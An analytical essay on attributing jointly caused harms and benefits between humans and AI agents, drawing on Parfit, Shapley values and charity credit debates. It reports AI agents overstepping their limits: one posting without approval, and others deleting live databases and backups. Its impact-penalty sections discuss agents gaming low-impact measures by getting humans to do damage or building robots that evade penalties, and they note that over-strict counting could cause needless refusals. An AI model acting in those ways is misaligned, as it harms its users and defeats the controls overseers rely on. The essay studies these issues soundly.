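# Counting jointly necessary human and AI contributions: the whole outcome for each, or a share of the total

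## A harm that needed both a human and an AI

When several parties cause an outcome together, there is more than one way to say how much of it belongs to each. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long argued over which to use, mostly with people and firms in mind. The question now also arises in software, where AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as writing code or changing files) work alongside people, and some failures occur only because of what both did. A contributor is a person, organisation or AI system whose act is among the causes of an outcome, and that act is its contribution.

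In an invented case, a company asks an AI coding agent for a script that removes duplicate customer accounts. The agent writes a faulty script that also deletes accounts with no duplicate. The agent has no access to the live database, but an engineer with administrator rights does, and she runs the script without testing it. The company loses 100 customer records. The loss required both the agent's script and the engineer's decision to run it.

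| Who acts | Set S | Records lost, v(S) |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | ∅ | 0 |
| Only the engineer (H) | {H} | 0 |
| Only the agent (A) | {A} | 0 |
| Both | {H, A} | 100 |

The last column gives the value function, v(S), which is the size of the outcome if only the contributors in the set S take part. Here the outcome is a loss, so a higher number is worse, but the arithmetic is the same for a benefit.

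Only the bottom row happened. The other three rows are counterfactuals, descriptions of what would have happened if somebody had acted differently. Measuring what a contributor did means comparing the actual outcome with one of these alternatives, called the baseline. A baseline has to specify both what the contributor does instead and what everyone else does meanwhile. For example, the agent's script makes a difference of 100 records if the engineer runs whatever script she has, but no difference if she stays idle.

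Contributions are jointly necessary when the outcome would not have happened if any one of them had been missing. This depends on the facts of the case, and a small change in those facts can make a contribution unnecessary. If the engineer would have written a script with the same fault without the agent, then v({H}) is also 100, and the agent's contribution was not necessary.

### Two ways to count

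Full-counterfactual accounting, or full counting for short, assigns each contributor the difference between what happened and what would have happened without that contributor. Sempere, in *Shapley values*, writes this as the value of the world minus the value of the world without the agent. For the engineer, that is v({H, A}) − v({A}) = 100 − 0 = 100, and for the AI agent, v({H, A}) − v({H}) = 100 − 0 = 100. The two counts sum to 200, although the company lost only 100 records. Sempere also repeats an example of a beneficial outcome, credited to the online commenter rohinmshah. Two donors each give $1,000 to a project that needs $2,000 and yields 15 units of good, and each can claim all 15.

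Share-of-total accounting divides the outcome among the contributors so that their shares add up to the whole. The simplest rule is equal division, which gives the engineer and the agent 50 records each. One more elaborate rule, the Shapley value, averages the value a contributor adds over all the orders in which the contributors could join. It also gives 50 each here, because the engineer and the agent have matching positions in the table.

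Both counts are arithmetically correct, but they are different kinds of figure. The figure of 100 comes from comparing two rows of the table. The figure of 50 does not appear in any row, and neither contributor could have saved exactly 50 records by staying out. It results from a rule for dividing the total, and whether that rule is a good one depends on what the division is for.

### Real cases are less tidy

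An incident at Meta in March 2026 is similar to the invented one. According to The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026), an engineer used an in-house AI agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on an internal forum. The agent posted its answer publicly on the forum without approval. The answer was wrong, an employee acted on it, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating, and its spokesperson, Tracy Clayton, said nobody had mishandled user data.

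Accounts of the incident tended to emphasize one necessary contribution over the other. The Information's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* (2026) led with an agent that had acted without approval. Clayton pointed to the person who followed the advice, and said that better knowledge or further checks by that person would have prevented the exposure. Both claims can be true. Clayton also noted that the agent had only posted bad advice, which a human could have done too. But full counting depends on whether somebody *would* have posted the same advice in the agent's absence, and the reporting contains no sign that anyone would have.

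Meta's case also had at least three contributors: the engineer who consulted the agent, the agent, and the employee who acted. If all three were necessary, full counting attributes the whole exposure to each of them, while equal division attributes a third to each.

The human part can also come first. Nolan (2026), in *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, describes how the engineer Alexey Grigorev was updating a website with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool. Because of a small setup mistake on his new laptop, the automation misidentified which systems were real and which were safe to delete, and it erased the live site and a database holding years of course material. He recovered the data with help from Amazon's cloud support. Grigorev wrote afterwards that he had "over‑relied on the AI agent" and that, by letting it both make and execute the changes, he had removed the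 checks that should have stopped the deletion. The order is the reverse of the invented case, but v(S) does not depend on order, so the table would look much the same.

A third incident involved PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental companies. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* reports founder Jer Crane's account that in April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the firm's production database and its backups with a single call to a cloud provider. No person ran the command, so if one takes the agent's access to live systems as given, v({A}) is the entire loss. Crane himself blamed an industry that connects agents to such systems faster than it builds safeguards. If the people who made those connections are also counted as contributors, the loss is joint again. The table therefore depends partly on where one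 decides to stop looking for contributors, and anyone who presents a count should state that decision.

### What the number is for

People count contributions like these for at least three reasons: to decide what a contributor should do, to settle who should pay or receive credit afterwards, and to find out what caused what. Much of the dispute between full counting and dividing the total depends on which of these purposes the count is meant to serve.

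When the engineer decides whether to run the script, it already exists, so 100 records depend on her choice. The agent decides earlier, without knowing whether anyone will run the script. Writing the faulty script carries an expected loss of 30 records if there is a 30% chance that somebody will run it, and 100 if somebody is certain to. The stake doesn't shrink for either of them because another contributor is also necessary, and the philosopher Derek Parfit rejected counting by shares for choices of this kind.

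Payments, unlike counts, usually have to add up to the total loss. If restoring each record costs $10, the loss is $1,000, and a company that billed both contributors for the full amount would collect $2,000. Dividing the loss into shares, which need not be equal, avoids this. The AI agent has no money of its own, so somebody still has to decide which firm pays its share.

Payment also gives people a motive to haggle over the baseline. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes pricing the actions of agents that alter ledgers, databases or production systems by comparing each action with a null action that the contract fixes beforehand. An operator who could choose the null action after seeing the charge would pick the one that made the agent's effect look smallest.

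An investigator who wants to know what caused the loss often doesn't need to assign shares, because the script and the act of running it were both causes. Defining "cause" is harder. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) separates two families of definitions of harm. A decision harms a person on a causal account if it is a cause of the harm, and on a counterfactual account if she would have been better off without that decision. The two accounts give the same result for both contributors in the deleted-records case. They can differ when the outcome is overdetermined, meaning that it would still have happened if any single contributor had acted differently. If two engineers run the faulty script at the same moment, the customers are no worse off than if only one had run it, yet it would be odd to conclude that neither engineer's act caused the loss.

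Amazon's dispute with the press over its outages conflates these questions. According to Nolan's summary, the Financial Times reported that an outage at Amazon's cloud division in December 2025 occurred after engineers let Kiro, the company's own AI coding tool, make changes. Amazon replied that the cause was a user error in configuring access controls, not a flaw in the tool, according to GeekWire's *Amazon pushes back on Financial Times report*. That reply addresses fault but leaves open whether the outage depended on what Kiro did, because even a tool with no flaws can make a change that is necessary for an outage.

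Amazon made a stronger claim about a later series of outages on its shopping site. It said that only one of them involved AI tools, and that in that case "the cause was unrelated to AI". On a counterfactual test, this is true only if the same error would have caused the same outage without the tool. Amazon's public statement does not establish that, and the internal documents that Nolan mentions do not establish the opposite. Those documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a trend of incidents, and CNBC reported that the reference disappeared before the meeting that was to discuss them.

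### When the count is part of the AI's objective

So far people have done the counting, after the event or before it. A designer can also build a count into the AI itself. An impact penalty is a term that the designer subtracts from an AI agent's objective in proportion to how much the agent changes the world. Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, write the objective as

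U = u − μR

where u is the utility of the task, R is the measured impact and μ is a weight that sets how much impact matters relative to the task. They put an upper limit on u and none on R, so that the agent cannot accept an enormous impact in exchange for an enormous gain. Now give the coding agent such an objective. Let the finished script be worth u = 60, let each lost record add 1 to R, let μ be 1, and let the agent foresee that the engineer will run the script. With full counting, R is 100 and U is −40, so the agent does better by writing nothing, which scores 0. With equal division, R is 50 and U is 10, and the agent hands over the script. If the baseline assumes an idle engineer, R is 0 and U is 60. The formula is the same in all three cases, and the agent's behaviour depends on a decision about joint outcomes that the designer has to make, whether or not the designer notices it.

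In published designs, the choice of baseline usually determines how joint contributions are counted. Work on side effects often uses a baseline in which the agent does nothing, as *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes in its survey of that literature. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) compared three baselines in small simulated worlds.

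Krakovna and colleagues' simplest baseline is the state of the world when the agent started. It penalizes the agent for irreversible changes that other people cause. In one simulated world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry human, and an agent with this penalty takes the dish off the belt to stop the human from eating it. They also tested an inaction baseline, the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the beginning. This baseline doesn't penalize the agent when the human eats the sushi, but it would count all 100 deleted records against the agent, because the script would not exist without it.

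The remaining option, stepwise inaction, replaces only the agent's latest action with doing nothing. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism* (2025) adopts it because it avoids penalising one action several times and never penalises inaction. Without a correction for delayed effects, it would assign the coding agent none of the loss, because the script already exists in the comparison world by the time the engineer runs it, and the records vanish in both worlds. Krakovna and colleagues correct for such delays by projecting both worlds forward from the moment of the action. The agent is then responsible for the whole loss again, apart from any discount for the delay, so none of the three baselines assigns it half.

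In *Overcoming Clinginess in Impact Measures*, Turner considers whether an agent should be penalised for what people do in response to it. If it is, it has a reason to restrain people so that their acts don't add to its penalty, which is the "clinginess" of the title. If it isn't, it can escape the penalty by getting people to do the damage. A coding agent, for example, could supply a destructive script without penalty so long as a human ran it. Turner could not find a way to distinguish manipulation from a person's own decision that avoided difficult value judgements about acceptable influence, and suspected that a better measure might need some equivalent of the Shapley value. A commenter on the post questioned whether the agent would restrain people, since immobilising them is itself a large effect and a penalty for human reactions might instead make the agent careful about influencing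 anyone.

Designers can also choose what an agent assumes about the others. Armstrong and Levinstein imagine two AIs that must aim a laser at an approaching asteroid, one supplying the x-coordinate and the other the y-coordinate. Each cares only about the case in which the other is switched off. In that case the laser misses, so giving a correct coordinate changes almost nothing and incurs almost no penalty. Both AIs therefore give correct coordinates, and the laser deflects the asteroid and saves the Earth, even though each AI's impact is near zero by its own measure. The scheme fails if the AIs can observe each other, because each must then act on an assumption it can see is false.

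## Why the full counts add up to more than the harm

In the deleted-records case, the engineer and the AI agent each count 100 records, although the company lost only 100. A little algebra shows where the other 100 come from. Assume that nothing happens if nobody acts, so that v(∅) = 0. The engineer's full count is v({H, A}) − v({A}), and the agent's is v({H, A}) − v({H}). Over-counting is the sum of these two counts minus the outcome itself, v({H, A}). One v({H, A}) cancels, which leaves

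over-counting = v({H, A}) − v({H}) − v({A})

Part of the outcome exists only because the engineer and the agent both acted. It is what remains of the whole outcome after subtracting what each would have caused alone. This part would disappear if either contributor stayed out, so both full counts include it, and their sum counts it twice.

| Case | v({H}) | v({A}) | v({H, A}) | Engineer's count | Agent's count | Over-counting |
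|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jointly necessary | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | +100 |
| Partly joint | 20 | 30 | 100 | 70 | 80 | +50 |
| Independent | 40 | 60 | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0 |
| Overdetermined | 100 | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | −100 |

In the independent case, the agent has its own access to the database, and its script and an unrelated slip by the engineer delete different records. The full counts add up to the total loss because no deletion required both of them. In the overdetermined case, the engineer and the agent each run a script that would have deleted the same 100 records by itself. Neither script makes a difference given the other, so both full counts are zero and their sum leaves out the entire loss. *Shapley values* gives the invention of calculus as an example. Newton and Leibniz would each have invented it without the other, so each has a full count of zero.

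For a group N of n contributors, the sum of the full counts exceeds the outcome by

(n − 1) × v(N) − the sum, over all contributors i, of v(N without i)

If every contributor is necessary, v(N without i) is zero for each contributor i, so the full counts sum to n times the outcome. The sum therefore grows if an investigator divides the contributors more finely, for instance by replacing "the company" with a manager and two engineers whose acts were all necessary. The agent's own count stays the same, because what would have happened without the agent doesn't depend on how the others are grouped.

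### A charity example

Often only part of an outcome depends on the combination. In an example from a 2018 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, a charity called the Against Malaria Foundation (AMF) commits $1 million to mosquito nets. This leads the Gates Foundation to add $400,000 that would otherwise have gone elsewhere. *Shapley values* uses the same example and assumes that the Gates money would have done half as much good elsewhere, equivalent to $200,000 spent on nets.

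Without AMF, the world would have had $0.2 million of value instead of $1.4 million, so AMF's full count is $1.2 million. Without the Gates Foundation, it would have had AMF's $1 million, so the foundation's count is $0.4 million. The counts sum to $1.6 million, which is $0.2 million more than the total value. The formula gives the same excess, 1.4 − 1.0 − 0.2 = 0.2. This excess is the gain from moving the Gates money to a better use, which required both AMF's commitment and the foundation's money.

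The Gates Foundation could object that the right comparison is with a world in which it still exists and funds the alternative. Its count then falls to $0.2 million, the two counts sum to $1.4 million, and the over-counting seems to have vanished. But the outcome has to use the same baseline. The Gates money now does $0.2 million of good whatever happens, so AMF and the foundation together added only $1.2 million, and the excess is $0.2 million again. When the baseline is not zero, the formula needs one more term:

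over-counting = v({H, A}) − v({H}) − v({A}) + v(∅)

In a second charity example, the full counts add up to less than the total. AMF again spends $1 million on nets, but this time the British aid department, DFID, would have spent $500,000 on nets if AMF had stayed out. Since AMF is there, DFID spends that money on something half as valuable. The total value is $1.25 million, while AMF counts $0.75 million and DFID $0.25 million. The sum is $0.25 million too low because the two funders are partial substitutes.

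### When a contributor changes only the chance of harm

Often nobody can say for certain whether a harm would have happened. Each contributor can then count how much its act raises the chance of harm, given what the other does. Suppose the chance of a data leak in a given month is normally 1%, but 5% if an engineer skips the review of access rules, 4% if an AI agent writes those rules, and 40% if both happen. The engineer counts 40 − 4 = 36 percentage points and the agent counts 40 − 5 = 35. Together they raised the chance by only 39 points, so their counts sum to 32 points too many. Those 32 points (40 − 5 − 4 + 1) are the part of the rise that occurs only when both act, and each count includes them.

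Epidemiologists use the same expression to measure how much disease two exposures cause through their interaction. Lee and Wu (2023), in *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data*, apply it to deaths from oral cancer among men in Taiwan. Compared with men who neither smoked nor chewed betel quid, a stimulant, the death rate was 2.09 times as high among those who only smoked, 3.81 times as high among those who only chewed, and 9.49 times as high among those who did both. For men who did both, the interaction is 9.49 − 3.81 − 2.09 + 1 = 4.59, more than half of the total rise of 9.49 − 1 = 8.49.

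Across all men, Lee and Wu attribute 19.7% of the deaths to smoking alone, 18.5% to chewing alone, 27.1% to the interaction and 34.7% to neither habit. Ending betel chewing would prevent 45.6% of the deaths, because it would also remove the interaction. Ending smoking would likewise prevent 46.8%. These two full counts add up to 92.4%, but ending both habits would prevent only 65.3%, because both counts include the 27.1% from the interaction.

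The 92.4% total includes more than a quarter of the deaths twice, even though it is below 100%. When a total is above 100%, the excess can also understate the over-counting. Lee and Wu cite a global study in which the separate shares of five risk factors for deaths from oesophageal cancer sum to 115.8%. Their method attributes 25.4% of those deaths to other causes, so removing all five factors would prevent 74.6%. The over-counting is therefore about 41 percentage points, much more than the 15.8 points by which the total exceeds 100%. These figures rest on assumptions that Lee and Wu call difficult to check, including that the risk factors occur independently and multiply each other's effects.

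### What the others do in the baseline

Every count so far relies on a claim about what the other contributors would have done. *the counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert* distinguishes two such claims. The first is that the others act as they would have without the contributor, and the second is that they do exactly what they did in reality. The post accepts only the first. Under the second, the Gates Foundation's $400,000 would stay in mosquito nets even without AMF, and AMF's count would drop from $1.2 million to $1 million. In the DFID example, the second would raise AMF's count from $0.75 million to $1 million, because it ignores the $500,000 that DFID was ready to spend on nets.

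If a software company credits an AI reviewer with every bug the reviewer found, it is making the frozen comparison. Without the tool, its engineers might have read the code more carefully and found some of those bugs themselves.

The order of events can mislead too. In the case of the two donors who must both give $1,000, *Shapley values* considers what happens if one waits until the other has paid. She then treats his gift as settled and credits herself with all 15 units of good and him with none, although each has a full count of 15. The same reasoning in the deleted-records case would attribute all 100 records to the engineer and none to the agent, merely because the engineer acted last. People often give the final approval in work with AI agents, so this mistake would tend to attribute the harm to them alone.

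The baseline also includes what the contributor itself does instead. Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021), in *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, study teams of AI agents that work towards a common goal over many steps. Under one method they examine, marginal contribution, each agent is blamed for the improvement it could have brought about by switching to its best policy while the others kept theirs. A policy is a rule for how to act in each situation, so the others can still react when the situation changes, which they couldn't do if their actions were held fixed.

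Triantafyllou and colleagues call a method valid if the total blame never exceeds the performance that the team lost. Marginal contribution fails this test. In the deleted-records case, either a good script or a careful engineer would have saved all 100 records, so each is blamed for 100 and the total is 200. Marginal contribution can also assign very little blame when an improvement requires several agents to change together. If the result improves only when two agents both switch to a new procedure, neither can improve it alone, so both receive zero blame.

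### Two AIs, an asteroid and a laser

A designer who chooses the baseline can make a joint effect disappear from every count. Armstrong and Levinstein used this deliberately in their asteroid case. They measure an AI's impact by comparing the world in which the AI comes on with the world in which it never does. In one version they describe the world by a very long list of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing figures of the Shanghai stock exchange. The penalty R is then the largest difference that switching on the AI makes to the probability of any combination of values:

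R = max over w of |P(V_w | X) − P(V_w | ¬X)|

Here X is the event that the AI comes on, ¬X is the event that it doesn't, and V_w is the list of values in a possible world w. Saving the Earth from an asteroid would change many of these values, so a single AI with a heavy enough penalty would refuse to aim the laser.

Armstrong and Levinstein's two AIs, Alice and Bob, avoid this because each supplies one coordinate for aiming a laser at an asteroid and considers only worlds in which the other is off and the laser misses. In reality, both are almost certainly on, and the laser deflects the asteroid.

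If saving the Earth has value 1, then v(∅), v({Alice}) and v({Bob}) are all 0 and v({Alice, Bob}) is 1. If each AI measures its impact assuming the other is on, each counts 1 and the sum is 2. If each assumes the other is off, each counts 0 and the sum is 0. More generally, for any two contributors with v(∅) = 0, counts that assume the other is absent sum to v({H}) + v({A}). This sum falls short of the outcome by exactly the amount that full counts exceed it, because full counts include the joint part of the outcome twice and the other counts leave it out.

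A commenter on *high impact from low impact*, an early version of the idea, objected that an AI would have to allow some chance that the right y-coordinate would arrive anyway. If Alice puts that chance at q, Alice's expected impact is q, which is zero only if Alice rules that out. Another commenter argued that designers who can make an AI act on an assumption it has reason to doubt don't need two coordinates. Armstrong replied that "deflect the asteroid without undue impact on the world" is hard to define, but that low impact and a false assumption are each easier to specify, and the scheme combines them. Still, as the second commenter's objection implies, the low impact comes entirely from the assumed baseline, and neither AI does anything to make the joint effect smaller.

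Armstrong later found a more serious flaw, which the early post had mentioned only in passing. Instead of outputting a number, Alice could build a robot that gives the right coordinate if Bob is off and does something quite different if Bob is on. Alice's penalty covers only the worlds in which Bob is off, so its objective doesn't restrain the robot when Bob is on, which is almost certain to be the case.

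In *Presidents, asteroids, natural categories, and reduced impact*, Armstrong tried to repair the scheme by requiring each AI to define its robot's goals using only variables whose probabilities change by less than a factor of 100 when the other AI is turned on. The goals couldn't mention a second robot, because meeting one is vastly more likely if the other AI is on. They could mention an asteroid strike, because in his example successful aiming would reduce the odds of one by only about a factor of ten. Commenters asked whether the AI could get around the rule by having its robot build another robot. It was also acknowledged in the discussion that a hundredfold rise in the probability of something like nuclear war would not be safe. Armstrong wrote that he was "not sure the idea is sound".

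Harms can go uncounted in the same way. Armstrong and Levinstein themselves list the risk that several AIs, each with a low impact by its own measure, have a large impact together. They propose making each AI indifferent to the existence and outputs of the others, which they describe as a patch. The asteroid case gives a reason to doubt this patch, because a similar indifference there allows a large joint effect to go uncounted.

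Turner, who raised the problem of clinginess, wanted a low-impact measure under which several agents together never do more than the sum of their impact budgets. The over-counting formula shows when a measure can guarantee this. Suppose a second AI agent replaces the engineer and each agent is allowed an impact of 10 records. With full counting, neither agent will join in a jointly necessary loss of 100, because each would count all 100. But if the loss is overdetermined, each counts zero and the budgets restrain neither agent. The baseline from the asteroid case stops the overdetermined loss but allows the jointly necessary one.

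Full counting therefore meets Turner's requirement whenever the full counts add up to at least the total harm. Dividing the total always meets it, because if each share stays within its budget, the shares together cannot exceed the combined budgets. When contributions are jointly necessary, full counting is stricter than the requirement, and this can make an agent refuse useful work.

### Is the excess an error?

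Suppose a company reviews ten outages. It finds that seven would not have happened without a change that an AI agent wrote, and that eight would not have happened without an engineer's approval. Both findings can be true, because five of the outages needed both. Adding the two counts and reporting fifteen outages would be wrong. But a manager deciding whether to take the agent off this work should use the full seven, provided people wouldn't write equally faulty changes in its place. Subtracting a share of the five joint outages would understate how many outages removing the agent could prevent.

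Members of the effective altruism community, who try to direct money and effort to where they do the most good, have debated the same problem for charities. In *Triple counting impact in EA*, Joey (2018) warned that if an achievement needs five organisations and each takes full credit, the movement will claim 500% of it. In one of his examples, a person gives $1,000 after contact with four organisations that may each have spent $500 on outreach. Each reports that it raised two dollars for every dollar spent, but together they spent $2,000 to raise $1,000.

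Joey compared this with an episode at the World Health Organization, where separate groups had estimated deaths from different diseases. For one lower-income country, the estimates for just four diseases added up to more than the country's total deaths. The comparison only partly fits, because deaths by disease are shares of a total, so at least one estimate must be wrong if they add up to more than 100%. Full counts of jointly necessary contributions exceed the total even when they are all accurate.

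*The counterfactual impact of agents acting in concert*, posted the next day, defended the individual counts but rejected adding them together. A comment under Joey's post illustrated the argument with a donor, Darren, who gives $1 million to effective charities only because of Giving What We Can (GWWC), an organisation that asks people to pledge part of their income. Darren's count compares reality with a world that lacks Darren but still has GWWC, while GWWC's count uses a world that lacks GWWC but still has Darren. Their joint count, which is $1 million, uses a world that has neither. The definition of a full count doesn't require the first two comparisons to add up to the third. Parfit also held that the excess is no objection to full counting.

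The reply's logic is right, but it doesn't change Joey's $2,000 figure. Another comment gave a simpler case: one organisation spends $6 on research, a second spends $6 on outreach that uses the research, and together they raise $10. A donor who pays for the outreach turns $6 into $10 if the research will happen anyway, but turns $12 into $10 if they have to pay for both. Each calculation is correct for its own decision, so a donor has to know which decision they face before using a published ratio.

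Published ratios can also distort comparisons between fields. In an example from *Shapley values*, saving a life takes four parties that each spend $5,000. Each can report a cost of $5,000 per life, although saving another life costs $20,000. With 100 such parties, the true cost would be $500,000, but each would still report $5,000. A reader who ranked fields by these figures would favour whichever field had the most necessary contributors.

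How often this matters depends on how many contributors are strictly necessary. A commenter from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, thought cases of strict necessity were fairly uncommon, because another group would often have done similar work later. The organisation rarely claimed more than 30% of the impact of a career change, and most often modelled its effect as bringing the change forward by six months to four years. Another commenter, who had evaluated policy campaigns, had asked organisations how much credit they deserved, but found answers such as "40%" hard to interpret. Asking when the policy change would have happened without them worked better. Both approaches are meant to measure v(N without i) more accurately, which often reduces the over-counting without any rule for dividing the total.

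GWWC has since adopted a rule for dividing credit, too. Whitfield (2025), in *Giving What We Can's 2023–2024 Impact Evaluation*, estimates that each pledge to give 10% of one's income leads to about $15,000 in donations to effective charities that would not have happened without GWWC. To avoid double counting, GWWC's guidance for 2025 assigns $10,000 to the work that brings in the pledge, whether GWWC or a partner organisation does it, and $5,000 to GWWC's continuing contact with the pledger. This split lets GWWC and its partners add up their reports. But if GWWC will stay in contact with new pledgers in any case, a partner's decision whether to recruit one more person affects the full $15,000.

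## Parfit's case against dividing the total

Giving What We Can's guidance assigns $10,000 to bringing in a pledge. That figure works for reporting but not for planning, because an organisation that counted a $15,000 pledge as $10,000 could give it up for another project worth $12,000. Parfit (1984) described the general form of this mistake in *Reasons and Persons*, as the first in his chapter "Five Mistakes in Moral Mathematics". He called it the Share-of-the-Total View, according to which each of several people who produce a benefit together produces only a share of it.

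People often claim that in a very large group one person's contribution makes no difference, so even someone who cares about others has no reason to contribute. To answer this excuse, Parfit first had to settle how to measure what one person's act achieves.

### The two rescue missions

In a case Parfit calls the First Rescue Mission, rising water has trapped a hundred miners in a shaft. A lift will bring them up if four people stand on a platform, because their combined weight works the levers that raise it. Five people could go. One of them could instead save ten other people elsewhere on her own, and the remaining four would still save the miners. She knows all of this.

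If all five go to the platform, equal division credits each of them with 20 lives. That is more than the ten lives she could save elsewhere, so a rescuer who chooses by her share joins the others, and those ten people die. If she goes elsewhere, 110 people live instead of 100.

A defender of shares could try to repair the view by subtracting from the fifth rescuer's share the amount by which her joining reduces the others' shares. Without her, each of the other four would have a share of 25. With her, each has 20, so her joining reduces their shares by a total of 4 × 5 = 20. Subtracting this from her own share of 20 leaves zero, so the revised view correctly implies that she should save the other ten people instead.

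The revised view fails in the Second Rescue Mission. A hundred lives are again in danger, but now the rescue needs all four of the people who could join it. One of them could instead save fifty other people alone. If she joins the rescue, her share is 25 lives, and nothing is subtracted from it, because the other three would save nobody without her. Since 25 is less than 50, the revised view implies that she should save the fifty, which leaves the hundred to die. Avoiding this result takes a second revision, which adds any increase she causes in the others' shares. Her joining raises each of their three shares from 0 to 25, so 75 is added to her own 25 and she is credited with saving 100 lives.

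| | First mission: join | First mission: go elsewhere | Second mission: join | Second mission: go elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal share | 20 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Revised view | 0 | 10 | 25 | 50 |
| Doubly revised view | 0 | 10 | 100 | 50 |
| Lives saved in total | 100 | 110 | 100 | 50 |

Only the doubly revised view ranks the acts correctly in both missions. It also gives the correct difference in lives saved, which is ten more from going elsewhere in the first mission and fifty more from joining in the second.

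By this point the shares have disappeared. Each of the four rescuers in the second mission counts all 100 lives, so, as Parfit remarks, this is no longer a version of the Share-of-the-Total View but "a quite different view". A line of algebra shows that this was bound to happen. Let s be the contributors' shares when contributor i takes part, and s′ the shares of the others when i stays out. Whatever the rule for dividing, the first set of shares sums to v(N) and the second to v(N without i). Therefore

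sᵢ + the sum, over all other contributors j, of (sⱼ − s′ⱼ) = v(N) − v(N without i)

The right-hand side is i's full count. The rule for dividing the total cancels out, so the result is the same whether or not the shares were equal. Starting from shares and then correcting them for their effect on everyone else's shares therefore gives the full count, but in more steps.

A more sophisticated rule for dividing the total doesn't help either without the same correction. The five people on the platform are interchangeable in saving the miners, so any rule that treats interchangeable contributors alike, and whose shares add up to the total, must give each of them 20. The Shapley value is such a rule. In *Shapley Values II*, Sempere (2020) examines how it fares against Parfit's criticisms.

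Parfit holds that each of the four people saves the hundred lives, "not by himself, but with the help of the others", a point he credits to a comment by Martin Hollis. This is his reply to some readers who find it absurd that all four should count as saving the same lives. We sometimes talk this way about joint work. If four people carry a piano downstairs, we understand that they all carried the same piano, and each can truthfully say that he carried a piano as long as he doesn't claim to have done it alone.

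### What counts as a benefit or a harm

Parfit puts the doubly revised view more simply as a principle he labels (C6). Under this principle, an act benefits someone "if its consequence is that someone is benefited more", and the same test applies to harm. Of the acts open to a person, the most beneficial is the one that leads to the greatest benefit for people overall.

To apply (C6), a person choosing between two acts adds up all the benefits that people would later receive if she did the first, subtracts the losses, and does the same for the second. The act with the larger net sum benefits people more, no matter how many other people's acts are also among the causes. Parfit thought that consequentialists, who judge acts by their outcomes, should accept (C6), and so should anyone who gives any weight to a duty to do good.

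Parfit says that (C6) departs from the ordinary meaning of "benefit" and "harm" in two ways. Normally, if I claim to have benefited someone, people take me to mean that I was the chief or immediate cause. Under (C6) the words are broader in this respect, because a remote cause is enough if the person would otherwise have gone without the benefit.

It also makes them narrower, because it excludes acts that were sufficient for a benefit but not necessary. Suppose I can save either one man's life or another man's arm. Somebody else will certainly save the life if I don't, but nobody else can save the arm. In everyday terms, I would do the first man a great favour by saving his life. According to (C6), I would not benefit him at all, because he lives either way, so I should save the arm.

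Both changes matter in the deleted-records case. The AI agent's script is only a remote cause of the loss, yet under (C6) the agent's act harms the company just as the engineer's does. But if a colleague would otherwise have run the same script a minute later, the engineer's act harms nobody in this sense, even though she deleted the records. Most managers would still want to speak to her about it. (C6) is compatible with that, because it uses "harm" only for the difference that an act makes.

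The narrower meaning is awkward for overdetermined harms, since no contributor then counts as harming anyone. In 1984 Parfit dealt with this by adding a principle about what groups do together. *The Second Mistake in Moral Mathematics* (2004) reports Eggleston's objection that this principle commits Parfit to treating mere participation as morally important, which is inconsistent with his reasons for rejecting shares. Parfit had already withdrawn the appeal to groups in a rough draft, *What We Together Do* (1988), but he kept the rule that my act harms you only if it is worse for you.

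### Choosing an act and judging it afterwards

The rescue missions are about a decision that somebody still has to make. Chappell (2021) presents the argument this way in *Parfit's Ethics*, saying that if shares guided our decisions, we would save 100 lives when we could have saved 110, or 50 when we could have saved 100. He adds that dividing such numbers by the size of the group yields no moral insight. That conclusion is too broad, because the two cases show only that a rescuer should not choose by her share. Somebody might want the shares for another purpose.

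Carter's short retelling in *Dilemmas* makes the gap easy to see because it states the view as two claims. The first is that if you and a friend together save 100 lives, you should get credit for 50. The second is that you should always act so as to save as many lives as you can. The wrong answers follow only if "as many as you can" means as many as the first claim credits to you. A person can therefore accept the first claim and still choose whatever saves the most lives in total. For example, after the Second Rescue Mission, a newspaper could credit each rescuer with 25 lives, and none of them would have a reason to regret joining.

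The same is true of costs. A reader of a recent essay on Parfit's argument brought up a case from the Talmud in which five people are sitting on a bench, a sixth joins them, and it breaks. The question is who should pay. Suppose the bench cost $300 and the six split the bill, so the newcomer pays $50. If he had instead sat on a $100 bench and broken it by himself, he would have owed the full $100. If he has to break one of them, he should break the $100 bench because that does less damage, even though he would pay twice as much. Splitting the bill may be fair, but he shouldn't choose a bench by comparing what he would owe.

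Parfit's 1988 draft separates questions about blame from the question of what makes the outcome best. In one of his examples, ten miners are all in shaft A or all in shaft B, with equal probability, and a rescuer has to close one of three floodgates before anybody can find out which. The first gate saves all ten if they are in shaft A and none if they are in shaft B. The second does the reverse. The third saves nine wherever they are. Closing either of the first two gates saves five lives on average, so the rescuer should close the third, although one of the others is certain to have been better. The rescuer is not to blame for the death of the tenth miner, who could have been saved, because Parfit ties blame to what a person had reason to believe.

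Uncertainty of this kind can also change the answer in the Second Rescue Mission. If the probability that the other three will turn up is p, joining saves 100p lives on average, so the rescuer should join only if p is more than one half. If she counted only her share, joining would be worth 25p lives, which is always less than the 50 she could save elsewhere, so she would stay away even if the others were certain to come.

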